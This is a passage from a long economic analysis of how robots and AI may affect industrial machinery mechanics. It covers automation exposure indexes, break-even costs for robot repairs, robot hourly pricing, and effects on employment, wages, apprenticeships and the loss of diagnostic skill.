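The first column of levels describes a job that robots barely affect. The mechanic's raw score on the other index could still be well above average, and it would be the same in all three columns.

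The carton machine could require level 2 or level 3. The factory around it suggests level 2 because it has a flat floor, good light and trained staff, much like a warehouse. Conditions behind the machine's guard are closer to level 3, because a welded bracket there doesn't appear on any drawing and bolts may snap. A robot that could work anywhere on the factory floor might still be unable to work inside the machine.

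Parts of the same repair can also differ in difficulty depending on where they are done. If a mechanic removes a gearbox and sends it to a workshop, a robot there could have proper clamps, fixed lighting and every tool within reach. Level 1 would be enough for the overhaul, but removing the gearbox from the machine would remain at the harder level. O\*NET has a single line for taking machinery apart, so a rater has to give both jobs the same score.

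The work that supports a main task causes a similar problem. 中村 explains that robots can weld, but a welding job also involves lining up heavy parts, reaching awkward places and checking the finished joint. 최 adds climbing ladders. A mechanic does this kind of work all day.

### What each score would register if robots improved

If a robot changed the bearings in a dozen worn gearboxes next year without help, the index by Sartor and colleagues wouldn't change, because it already assumes that robots have the necessary capabilities. It would change if researchers added a capability to the 16, or if O\*NET revised its description of the mechanic's job. Webb's score would change only if somebody patented the robot and the patent used words like those in the task descriptions. A patent on a robot foundation model might not use such words, because it could describe a general method of learning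 movements without mentioning bearings.

The Anthropic index could rise from year to year, but in steps. If a robot did a task for the first time under controlled conditions, the task would go from level 0 to level 1. If the robot then became twice as fast or failed half as often, the level might not change, even though those improvements could decide whether the robot is worth having in a plant.

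Robots' physical abilities have improved slowly over the long run. Anthropic estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. At that pace, they would become able to do about 18% of the remaining physical work in ten years. That average includes years well before robot foundation models existed, and robots have recently improved faster on light tasks where nothing is hidden from view. But progress on repair may be slower than the average, even if robots improve faster overall, because they usually master easier tasks first.

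### Which score is useful to whom

The index by Sartor and colleagues is of little help in choosing a manual trade, because construction, farming, transport, production and repair all score between 0.92 and 1.12. The Anthropic index is more useful for this, since it gives drivers and warehouse workers much higher exposure than repairers. However, it describes only the robots of 2026, and a 20-year-old apprentice may work until 2071. If robots kept up the 2% pace for those 45 years, they would by then be able to do about 60% of the physical work they can't do now. An apprentice might reasonably take repairers' low score as good news for the next few years but not rely on it for a whole career.

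An occupation's average score is also of little use to a firm, which has to decide about particular jobs on particular machines. The four levels are more useful. A maintenance manager could go through a year of work orders, note the hours each recurring job takes, and mark the lowest level at which a robot could do it in that plant. Greasing 300 accessible motors might need only level 2, while work on the carton machine's gearbox would need level 3. The manager would then have a short list of jobs worth a trial, but would still have to compare prices, since Anthropic estimates that robots are currently cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

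Governments can use both indexes. An index of demonstrated abilities would help them plan training by showing when robots start to do a kind of work, if somebody updates it every year with the same method. A jump in the level of repair tasks would be an early warning, perhaps years before employment figures changed.

Deciding where retraining money might eventually be needed also requires a map of exposure. Sartor and colleagues made one by averaging their scores over the occupations in each industry and then over the industries in each US county. About 18% of workers are in industries with high exposure to robots, ranging from 7% in the District of Columbia to 31% in Wyoming. In Indiana and Kentucky, the share is nearly a quarter. The map doesn't show mechanics' exposure separately, because a mechanic in a food plant is averaged with the packers, and robots can already do far more of the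 packers' work.

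## When a robot repairer would cost less than a person

Even if a robot could replace the bearing in the carton machine's gearbox, the food plant would still have to decide whether the robot is cheaper than its mechanic. That depends more on how often the same repair comes up than on the robot's price.

### The break-even rule

Before a robot can do a repair, somebody has to train or program it for the job, make any special tools, try it out on the machine and check that it is safe. Call the cost of this preparation *F*. A mechanic does the repair for *H*. The robot does it for *R*, which covers electricity, upkeep, supervision and hire of the robot for the hours it works. The robot saves *H* − *R* each time, so it pays for its preparation if the number of repairs, *n*, is large enough:

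*n* > *F* / (*H* − *R*)

In an illustrative case, preparation costs $50,000, the mechanic takes six hours at $40 an hour ($240), and the robot takes nine hours at $10 an hour ($90). The robot saves $150 per repair and breaks even after about 333 repairs. The carton machine needs a new gearbox bearing about once every six years, so 333 repairs would take about 2,000 years on one machine, or 40 years in a plant with 50 identical machines.

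A cheaper robot would help little, because even if *R* were zero, the plant would need 208 repairs to recover the $50,000. For a repair that comes up only once, preparation has to cost less than $150, which pays for less than four hours of work at the mechanic's rate.

The formula also assumes that the robot always succeeds. If a mechanic has to redo one repair in five from the start, the average saving falls to $102 and the break-even point rises to 490 repairs, not counting any damage. AI can also raise the break-even point by making the mechanic cheaper. If software saved the mechanic one hour per repair but didn't help the robot, *H* would fall to $200 and the robot would need about 455 repairs to break even.

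### When the line is waiting

Suppose a stopped line loses $2,000 an hour, and the robot takes three hours longer than the mechanic to repair it. The robot saves $150 in labour on each repair but adds $6,000 in lost production. It would be worth using only where a stop costs less than $50 an hour, which could be true during a planned shutdown or on a machine with a spare beside it.

Three extra hours on a six-hour job is also optimistic. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, according to Epoch AI. If the robot took three times as long as the mechanic, the bearing job would take 18 hours and the extra lost production would cost $24,000.

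If the machine stopped at night and the nearest technician was two hours away, a robot on site could start first. The technician would still finish the bearing job sooner, in eight hours including the drive, compared with nine for the robot. The robot does better on short jobs. Replacing the damaged sensor cable might take the technician half an hour after the drive. A robot that needed three times as long would finish in an hour and a half, one hour before the technician, and save $2,000 of production. If it needed five times as long, the two would finish at the same time.

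But a night-shift operator trained in lockout could perhaps plug in the new cable with an AI model's guidance, and the plant already pays the operator. The robot also costs money on nights when nothing breaks.

### What a robot costs per hour

Published figures for a robot's hourly cost differ more than tenfold, mainly because they include different things. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026) compares $2 from the consultancy Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early industrial use. Roland Berger's figure covers energy, software, the network and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself.

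The best public evidence comes from a securities filing by Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit carries baskets at the Schaeffler plant. Agility charges about $8,500 a month for the robot, its software and its maintenance, plus a $25,000 deployment fee, according to Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*. Spread over five years, that is about $107,000 a year. The hourly cost then depends on how much the robot works:

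| Use of the robot | Cost per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Two 10-hour shifts, six days a week | $17 |
| 68 hours a week | About $30 |
| 40 hours a week | $51 |
| 10 hours a week | $206 |

Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits, so Digit is cheaper only if it works more than about 68 hours a week. This assumes Digit does as much work per hour as a person, and Rojas notes that Agility hasn't published how many boxes Digit moves. JPMorgan estimates that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids, which would double every figure in the table.

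A repair robot would be unlikely to get 68 hours of work a week in one plant, because breakdowns are irregular. The $10 an hour in the bearing example therefore requires a robot that is cheaper than Digit or has plenty of other work. At $17 an hour, the nine-hour repair would cost $153 and the break-even point would rise to about 575 repairs. At $51 an hour, it would cost $459, nearly twice the mechanic's price, and no number of repairs would recover the cost of preparation. To break even, a plant that leased a robot at Digit's price only for night breakdowns would have to avoid about 54 hours of lost production a year, which is about one quick cable repair a week.

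Prices are falling, though. Minevich reports that Agility models the cost of its next robot at roughly $400,000 over five years, about a quarter less than the current lease and fee. He also suggests that robot firms should sell completed work instead of machines. A plant could then pay per repair and avoid the risk of preparing a robot it rarely uses, but the seller would still have to recover *F*.

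### Why small factories have few robots

Factories have long faced the same problem with ordinary industrial robots. Integration, which means designing the robot's workplace, connecting it to other machines and programming it, can cost more than the robot. According to Automation World's *Cobots and the rise of lean integrators*, a traditional integration contract rarely costs less than $250,000, nearly three times the $90,000 that Minevich uses as the price of an industrial robot. If preparing a robot for the gearbox repair cost $250,000, it would take about 1,670 repairs to break even.

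Agility's $25,000 fee is far lower, about 5% of what a customer pays over five years. But Digit carries standard containers between fixed points. Reaching behind a welded bracket and pulling a bearing off a worn shaft would take much more preparation, at least with present robots.

*The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (Berger and Armstrong, 2022) contrasts the popular fear that robots will displace workers with the scarcity of robots in most American plants, particularly small and medium ones. Suzanne Berger's team at MIT visited 34 manufacturers with up to 500 employees in Ohio, Massachusetts and Arizona, and brought a roboticist because it expected to find robots. Only one manufacturer, an Ohio plant backed by a Japanese multinational, had bought robots in large numbers in the previous five years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America's small and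 mid-sized*. The other Ohio plants had bought one robot in total.

Benjamin Armstrong said in 2022 that slightly less than 10% of US manufacturers had industrial robots, MIT Sloan reports. He gave high integration costs, design limits and workforce problems as reasons. MIT roboticist Julie Shah says the cost of integration and the skills it requires also keep smaller firms from using robots designed to work beside people, according to MIT Sloan.

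The Body Problem's *The Robots Nobody Bought* cites a count in which 1.6% of manufacturing plants with five workers or fewer had robots, compared with 41% of those with a thousand or more. The article attributes the gap to integration costs that small plants can't spread over enough work. The break-even rule would predict such a gap, but large plants also have more capital and more engineers, which could also explain it. These robots do production work, which repeats thousands of times a day, far more often than repairs do even in a large plant.

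Software could also cost more than the labor it replaced. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 23% of the wages US firms paid for tasks done by eye went to tasks that computer vision could do for less at the time. In one example, five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system could save the bakery at most about $14,000 a year, less than it would cost to develop and run. The camera is cheap, but somebody has to train the system on that bakery's ingredients.

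That training cost depends on how varied the work is. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates it for over 420 tasks from the number of judgements each task requires and the number of possible answers to each judgement. One task requires 20 judgements with two possible answers each, while identifying an animal may require a single judgement among 500 species. A repair robot would face both kinds of variety because it would have to recognise many parts, each of which may be worn, rusted or altered.

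The bakery example is also out of date in a way that favours automation. A general-purpose AI model can now check a photograph of flour for spoilage without special training, so a bakery could try this for almost nothing. If general-purpose robots developed in the same way, *F* could fall just as sharply.

### Anthropic's comparison of robots and wages

Anthropic's September 2026 study compared the cost of robots and people across the whole US economy by estimating what a robot would cost per year to do the same amount of work as a person. 中村 explains that the robot's costs include purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. Palihapitiya (2026) points out in *Physical AI*, an investor's review of the industry, that a robot that works faster or needs less help therefore costs less for the same work, even if its purchase price stays the same.

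Robots were cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks by working time, although they can do 34% in at least some settings. Packing is one of the jobs where they can compete on price. But Choi reports that automating a welder's whole job, including the lifting, climbing and checking around the weld, would cost about five times as much as a person. A robot that could only pull bearings would still leave the employer paying most of a mechanic's wages.

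If robot prices keep falling by about 3% a year, as they have in the past, robots will be cheaper than people for 10% of tasks in about 40 years, when costs will have fallen by about 70%. After the first seven years, costs would be down about 20%, and robots would be cheaper for only 0.8% of tasks.

The calculation holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, so it probably overestimates how long robots will take to become as cheap as people. If the cost of automated welding fell 3% a year, it would take about 53 years to match the cost of a welder. If welders' wages also rose 1% a year, it would take about 40 years.

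Other assumptions may make robots look cheaper for repair work than they would be. An annual cost suits jobs that go on all year, such as packing. A plant wouldn't have enough gearbox bearing repairs to keep a robot busy all year, so it would have to spread the cost of preparation over fewer repairs. The costs, like the study's exposure levels, are also Claude's estimates. A share as small as 0.3% could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but even at 1%, people would be cheaper for nearly all work.

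### How fast costs could fall

A past trend is a weak guide if the technology has changed, and robot foundation models did not exist for most of the period behind the 3% figure. Anthropic therefore also modelled rapid advances in robotics, with costs falling up to four times as fast. In that scenario, according to Palihapitiya, robots become cheaper than people for 10% of work around 2040. He suggests that investors are betting on AI to speed up robotics in this way. Robotics start-ups raised a record $33 billion in the first half of 2026.

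*Disruptive economics of humanoid robots*, by RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, predicts a much faster fall. In its forecast, the cost of humanoids relative to their capability drops by at least 90% every eight years, equivalent to 25% a year. The table shows how much the rate matters. Anthropic's 10% share requires a 70% fall, and an 80% fall would make the automated welding as cheap as a welder.

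| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Years to fall 70% | Years to fall 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | Past trend | 40 | 53 |
| 8% | Average needed for a 70% fall by 2040 | 14 | 19 |
| 12% | Four times the past trend | 9 | 13 |
| 25% | RethinkX | 4 | 6 |

RethinkX's starting cost estimate looks too low. It put the first humanoids at $2 to $10 an hour in 2025, but a leased Digit costs $17 an hour in late 2026, even if it works 120 hours a week. In RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future*, a $10,000 robot that works 22 hours a day for five years provides labour at about 25 cents an hour. The purchase price alone comes to 25 cents an hour over those 40,000 hours, so the estimate includes nothing for electricity, upkeep, supervision or preparation. RethinkX's other forecast puts a robot's working life at only about 20,000 hours.

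A $10,000 robot would change the economics of occasional work. If it worked only ten hours a week for five years, its purchase price would come to less than $4 an hour. A plant could then afford to leave it idle between breakdowns, as it does with a crane or a spare pump.

Mass production is the most obvious way to reach such a price. Tesla told investors in October that it had begun early production on a line designed to build a million Optimus humanoids a year. Palihapitiya calculates that at full output, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. The cost of many manufactured goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. Suppose that percentage is 15 for humanoids and that manufacturers have built 10,000 so far. After seven doublings, they would have built 1.28 million, and a new one would cost 68% less to build.

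That is close to the 70% fall in Anthropic's calculation, but applies only to the machine. If the machine makes up half of a robot's total cost and nothing else changes, the total falls by 34%. Tesla's line is also far from its design capacity.

The consultancy Bain predicts that within five years robots will do a wide range of physical tasks at a cost similar to or lower than that of human labour. It assumes that humanoids will fit into existing workplaces without major changes, adapt to them and work around the clock. Yet Bain thinks it is too soon for most companies to spend much on them. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), estimates that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours, but that adoption may take decades. The 57% includes work that software could automate, and it counts work whether or not automating it would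 save money.

For light production work, Anthropic's faster scenario seems more plausible than the past trend, given the money going into robots and their recent progress. For repairs, the optimistic forecasts predict the cost of an hour of robot work but mostly leave out *F*, the largest cost for a plant with one old machine.

### Cheaper preparation

Some evidence suggests that AI can cut the cost of preparation. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight researchers with no robotics expertise split into two teams and programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, completed every task that either team had managed, at least ten times faster, according to OraCore's *Anthropic’s robodog test shows physical agentic AI is arriving*.

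But *F* also includes tools, safety checks and trials on the real gearbox. If programming accounts for $20,000 of the $50,000, a tenfold cut in programming costs would reduce *F* to $32,000, and the robot would still need about 213 repairs to break even. Fetching a beach ball also doesn't require force or a tight fit.

A larger saving would come from robots that can do new jobs without preparation. Palihapitiya reports the robot maker Figure's claim that adding videos of people to its training data raised the share of tasks its robot fully completed, in 30 homes it had never seen, from 9% to 56%. That is a big improvement in applying skills to new places, though household tasks rarely involve seized parts. If such progress extended to repair, developers would bear most of *F* and spread it across thousands of customers, and the plant would pay only for setting up the robot at the machine.

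This is also the best argument for a humanoid over a specialised repair machine. Travis Kalanick, who runs the industrial AI company Atoms, considers humanoids suitable for "low-scale tasks in human environments" and prefers specialised machines for industrial work. Repairing one old carton machine is industrial work, but it is also a low-scale task in a place built for people, and it could never recover the cost of preparing a specialised machine.

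For standard parts, a contractor might not have to wait for such a general robot. If the same preparation worked for 2,000 similar gearboxes at different plants, and each needed a bearing change every six years, the contractor would do about 333 repairs a year and recover the $50,000 in the first year, before travel costs. The carton machine's gearbox would be a poor candidate because somebody would first have to cut away the bracket.

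## Effects on jobs, pay and training

AI can change how many mechanics a plant employs long before a robot can replace a mechanic at a reasonable price. When software helps a mechanic find a fault faster, the repair still needs the mechanic but takes fewer hours. The effect on employment then depends mostly on how much more maintenance plants buy, and the effect on pay depends on which tasks mechanics still do.

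### How automation can shrink or enlarge a trade

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a collection of tasks, each done by a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A machine that takes over a task displaces the people who did it. It also lowers the cost of the product, so customers buy more, which raises demand for workers in the tasks machines can't do. Over time, firms also create new tasks for people, such as programming and repairing the machines.

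Suppose a maintenance contractor employs 100 mechanics, and AI cuts the average repair time by 30%, from 6 hours to 4.2. The contractor would then need 100 × 0.7 × (1 + *g*) mechanics, where *g* is the growth in the number of repairs.

| Growth in repairs | Mechanics needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 70 |
| 20% | 84 |
| 43% | 100 |
| 60% | 112 |

If each repair takes 30% less labour, employment rises only if customers order at least 43% more repairs. That is a lot to expect from the lower price, because the bill falls by only 15% if labour makes up half of it and parts and travel make up the rest.

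Lower prices probably wouldn't increase demand for emergency repairs much, because a plant with a stopped line will already pay almost any price to restart it. They are more likely to bring in work that plants now put off, such as overhauling a carton machine that stops twice a shift. They could also lead owners to keep old machines longer. But condition monitoring may reduce the number of repairs by preventing some breakdowns.

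New tasks could make up the difference. If repairs grew by 20%, the contractor would need 84 mechanics, and maintaining customers' new sensors and robots might occupy another 16. Ford is a real example of this shift. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Ford CEO sees blue-collar workers using AI as a 'companion'* that the company has more than 10,000 skilled-trades workers, whose work is moving from conveyors towards repairing robots and handling optical fibre. He doesn't report whether the new work takes more hours than the old.

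Bank tellers are the best-known case in which growing demand made up for most of the labour saved. According to the economist James Bessen, cash machines helped cut the number of tellers in an average US urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004, but banks opened 43% more urban branches. Together those changes imply only about 7% fewer tellers. The extra demand only delayed the decline, because teller numbers later fell as customers moved to online banking.

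Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but save little money. For example, a robot that did repairs for 5% less than a mechanic would displace the mechanic, but the lower price would bring in hardly any extra work.

### Why pay depends on which tasks go

David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation raises pay in an occupation if it removes the tasks that need little expertise, because the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it. If it removes the expert tasks, they argue, more people qualify, so pay falls but employment can grow.

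Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple tasks, such as copying and adding figures, and the remaining work required more judgement. Their pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost more of the work that had required skill, and their pay fell while their numbers grew. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across US occupations over four decades. They measured expertise from the wording of task descriptions, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use rarer words. This is a clever way to compare hundreds of jobs, but it could easily miss manual skill, which workers often can't put into words.

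Mechanics usually need expertise to diagnose a fault. If an AI model finds the damaged sensor cable and an operator plugs in a new one, the repair no longer requires that expertise. The plant could give such repairs to people with much less training, and mechanics who mainly did them would face more competition and lower pay.

Replacing the gearbox bearing is different because the physical work also takes expertise. If AI took over the diagnosis, the parts orders and the records, the mechanic would spend more of the day on work that few people can do. If the expertise argument is right, mechanics would then earn more, but there would be fewer of them.

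The outcome therefore depends on how employers divide the work. A plant could keep mechanics who do every task with AI's help, or it could split the job between AI-guided operators who change cables and sensors and a few specialists who handle seized, bent and broken parts. A split would probably widen the pay gap within the trade. According to Lichtenberg, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, hopes AI will ease the shortage of technicians by helping workers build expertise faster. If it does, that expertise will become less scarce, which tends to hold down pay.

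### What industrial robots did to jobs

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the most cited evidence that robots reduce jobs and pay, compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. It found that places whose industries were adopting robots quickly did worse than others. To separate the effect of robots from local problems, it predicted adoption from how quickly the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. The employment effect equals roughly three jobs lost nationally per robot.

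Other studies had different results. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), a study of 17 countries, found that robots raised productivity without a significant effect on total hours worked, although less-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), a study of Germany, found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the losses. Many factory workers took on new tasks at the same plant.

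Researchers disagree partly because they count workers at different sets of firms. Firms that buy robots often hire more people, as Koch, Manuylov and Smolka found in Spain (*Robots and Firms*, 2021). But these firms may grow by taking business from competitors. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo included those competitors in a study of French manufacturing and found that employment fell across the industry. National institutions may also matter, since German firms are more inclined to retrain workers than American firms are.

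These studies mostly concern robots that weld, paint or move parts in production. Mechanics maintain those robots, so the effect on them could be the opposite of the average effect on factory workers. Anders Humlum's study of Danish firms comes closer to separating mechanics from production workers. Firms that adopted robots cut production workers, such as assemblers and welders, and hired more technical staff, including skilled technicians and engineers. That supports the idea that automation creates maintenance work, though Humlum's technical group includes many workers who aren't mechanics.

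Over the past 50 years, according to Anthropic's robot study, jobs more exposed to robots had greater declines in pay and employment than other jobs. General repair is among the less exposed jobs, so this pattern is mildly reassuring for mechanics. But it is only an association, and imports from China and the decline of trade unions hit many of the same factory jobs. Robots that can repair machines would also change which jobs are exposed.

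Exposure has also been an unreliable guide to individual occupations. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with changes in US employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Employment did worse in the high-risk and moderate-risk groups than in the low-risk group, but wages rose in all three. Frey and Osborne gave industrial machinery mechanics a 67% probability of automation, near the top of the moderate group, yet the US government expects the trade to grow much faster than average.

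### Projections to 2035

The US government's latest projection, reproduced by the careers site Assessment.com, is that the number of industrial machinery mechanics will rise from 446,900 in 2025 to 526,600 in 2035. The figures below for machinery maintenance workers and millwrights are a year older.

| Group | Period | Projected change in jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial machinery mechanics | 2025–35 | +18% |
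| Machinery maintenance workers | 2024–34 | −3% |
| Millwrights | 2024–34 | About 0% |
| All installation, maintenance and repair | 2025–35 | +5.4% |
| All production work | 2025–35 | −0.4% |
| All office and administrative support | 2025–35 | −4.0% |
| All US jobs | 2025–35 | +3.5% |

The figures for the broad groups come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The decline for maintenance workers comes from workxyz.pages.dev's *Maintenance Workers, Machinery*, a page that repeats the Bureau's figures. The Bureau projects 69,200 more jobs by 2034, or 13%, for all three trades combined, and the millwrights' figure is what remains after subtracting the other two.

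Compared with mechanics, maintenance workers do simpler jobs, such as cleaning, greasing and basic adjustments. The Bureau apparently expects plants to need more people who can find and fix difficult faults and slightly fewer who do only routine upkeep.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics probably projects this growth because it expects factories to employ more mechanics for every production worker. About half of the workers in these trades are in manufacturing, where the Bureau expects only 0.6% more jobs by 2035, too few to explain the growth. If the number of mechanics in manufacturing grew at that rate, the number elsewhere would have to grow by about 35% to reach the projected total. Vault, a careers site, quotes the Department of Labor's explanation that automated machinery creates jobs for mechanics because somebody has to keep it running. Conveyors, for example, have belts, motors and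 rollers that need regular care.

Data centres probably add only a little to demand for machinery mechanics. The Bureau projects 120,400 more jobs in computing infrastructure and related services, a rise of 25%. Even if one in twenty of those jobs went to machinery mechanics, that would be about 6,000, compared with 79,700 for the whole trade. The effect on electricians is likely to be larger, because data centres need extensive wiring and new power supplies.

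According to Anthropic's report on observed exposure, the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have predicted little better than extending past trends would have. Extending past trends can't account for a robot that changes bearings, or an AI model that lets an operator do much of the diagnosis. The projection for mechanics is therefore good evidence that demand has been growing, but weaker evidence of what demand will be in 2035.

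### Who claims a shortage, and what wages suggest

Employers say they can't find enough skilled workers. Fore (2026), in *Skilled trades leaders admit ‘nothing is future-proof’*, reports 1.7 million openings a year in the US skilled trades until 2034 and says about a quarter of the 18 million workers are over 55. The people he quotes include the president of Ford Philanthropy and the chief executive of Carhartt, which makes work clothes. Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, the workforce arm of a manufacturers' association, warned in 2024 that 1.9 million US manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2033.

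These organisations know the industry, but most of them would also benefit from a larger supply of trained workers. Ford could hire more cheaply, and Carhartt would sell more work clothes.

The figures are also less alarming than they sound, because an opening is any job that somebody has to fill, including one whose last holder moved to a different occupation. For machinery mechanics, the previous projection was 45,700 openings a year, according to O\*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*. Only about 7,000 of those were new jobs, and the other 85% were replacements, which every large occupation needs.

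Retirement also accounts for a minority of the openings. If every skilled-trades worker over 55 left within ten years, their departures would create about 450,000 openings a year, roughly a quarter of the 1.7 million. Skilled-trades workers are not unusually old, since about 23% of all employed Americans are 55 or over.

The government's monthly survey counts vacancies by industry, not by trade, so it can't show whether maintenance workers are getting harder to find. Vacancies in manufacturing as a whole fell by roughly half between 2022 and 2025. That doesn't suggest a worsening shortage, but a plant can hire fewer production workers and still be unable to find a controls technician.

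Pay is a better test, because employers who can't find workers normally offer more. Willjobs, a careers site that uses the Bureau's data, lists mechanics' median pay in 2024 as $63,760. By May 2025 it was $64,520, a rise of 1.2%. Over the same year, median pay for all US workers rose about 3% and consumer prices rose 2.4%, so mechanics' median pay fell relative to both.

One year of data is weak evidence. The survey pools responses from three years, which hides sudden changes, and it leaves out overtime and signing bonuses. Hiring many trainees could also lower the median wage even if everyone's pay rose. Still, a severe national shortage should have produced larger raises than this. The wage data fit better with local shortages or shortages of particular skills, such as programming old PLCs. They are also consistent with employers struggling to hire at the wage they want to pay.

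Fewer workers lose their jobs to automation when there is a real shortage. If a plant has two unfilled mechanics' jobs and AI saves two mechanics' worth of work, nobody has to be laid off. If the plant could have filled those jobs by paying more, AI removes the pressure to raise pay.

### Office workers who move into the trades

Even if machines never become able to do mechanics' work, AI could hurt mechanics by pushing other people into their trade. Farley expects AI to eliminate jobs in finance, call centres and entry-level programming. Some people who lose those jobs, and some young people who would have taken them, may become mechanics instead.

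The number of office workers who move into the trade depends on how many office jobs disappear. About 18 million Americans work in office and administrative support, so the Bureau's projected 4% decline would remove roughly 700,000 jobs by 2035. If one in twenty of the displaced workers became a machinery mechanic, 35,000 people would enter the trade over ten years. They would fill about 8% of its openings, which the trade could easily absorb. But if AI removed 20% of the office jobs, the same calculation gives 180,000 entrants, enough to fill nearly 40% of all openings, and employers would have little reason to raise pay.

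The one-in-twenty figure is a guess and may well be too high. The work is physical, often dirty and sometimes done at night, and an apprenticeship takes years that a 50-year-old accountant may not want to spend. Most displaced workers look first for something close to their old job. School leavers would probably have a larger effect. Enrolment at US community colleges that focus on vocational courses rose 16% in 2023, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, but it was recovering from the pandemic, and few of those students could have been reacting to AI.

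Schools may slow any shift towards the trades. Fore cites a survey in which 95% of school counsellors considered trade school a good option, but only 54% often recommended vocational or trade school and 28% often recommended an apprenticeship. But young people do respond to automation. Dauth and colleagues found that robots in Germany led them away from vocational training and towards university. If AI now threatens office work more than factory work, young people could move back towards vocational training.

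AI guidance would make it easier to enter the trade. A former office worker who can follow an AI model's instructions and has completed lockout training might do simple repairs within months. New entrants would compete mostly for the easy jobs, so an experienced mechanic who can free a seized bearing would feel the competition much later.

### Fewer easy jobs to learn on

Apprentices learn on simple repairs before difficult ones. Someone who has changed fifty sensor cables knows where cables chafe, how old plugs stick and what a sound connection feels like. If operators change the cables with help from AI models, apprentices may first meet those problems during a hard repair.

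Simple repairs also help pay for apprentices' training. Suppose an apprentice costs a plant $45,000 a year and does simple repairs worth $35,000, for a net cost of $10,000. If AI-guided operators took over half of those repairs, the net cost would rise to $27,500. Each plant would then have a stronger reason to hire mechanics trained elsewhere, even though all the plants need someone to train them.

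Surgery offers the clearest evidence from skilled manual work that new technology can reduce trainees' practice. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) studied how trainees learned robotic surgery in US hospitals. In traditional operations, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part throughout. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do nearly everything alone, and many trainees got very little practice. The few who became skilled often did so by bending the rules, for example by practising with little supervision. Apprentice mechanics could also lose practice if an AI model reads the drawings and the mechanic no longer needs a helper.

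*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents has grown. By August, the agents' interactive hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Anthropic is an unusual company and its technical staff do office work, so this is only a weak warning of what could happen in a trade such as industrial maintenance, where AI does much less of the work.

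The projected fall in the number of machinery maintenance workers is consistent with this, but it is small, and about one in ten of these jobs still opens up each year. Many apprentices also drop out for reasons unrelated to AI. Fore reports that fewer than half of US apprentices finish their training, so better support for those who start could add more mechanics than AI is likely to keep out of the trade.

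AI could also improve training. In *AI Should Make Apprentices Faster, Not Contractors Thinner* (2026), Tsipursky argues to plumbing and heating contractors that AI can take over repetitive preparation and leave apprentices more time to practise the decisions that matter. This is an opinion, but research on customer support offers some evidence for it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied over 5,000 support agents and found that an AI assistant helped beginners most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it. It is unclear whether this carries over to repair, because much of what apprentices learn is manual skill.

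A plant could make sure its apprentices still get practice by reserving some easy repairs for them. It would lose a little production time now and benefit only after several years, so a plant short of mechanics today might not do it.

### Losing the skill of diagnosis

Experienced mechanics could lose skills too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator has to step in when the system fails, but gets little practice because it normally works. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant still have skills from running it by hand, but their successors never learn them.

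The same could happen with diagnosis. If an AI model takes over 180 of the 200 faults a mechanic diagnoses each year, the mechanic is left with the 20 that the model could not diagnose. These may result from an undocumented change, or they may come and go, like the fault caused by the carton machine's damaged cable. The mechanic may find them harder to diagnose than before, having seen fewer ordinary faults to compare them with.

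Pilots' thinking skills can fade faster than their hand skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If mechanics are similar, those who rely on AI would keep their hand skills but might not notice when it identified the wrong part as faulty.

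A study of doctors provides more direct evidence of the risk from AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. When working without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI within months. But the study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

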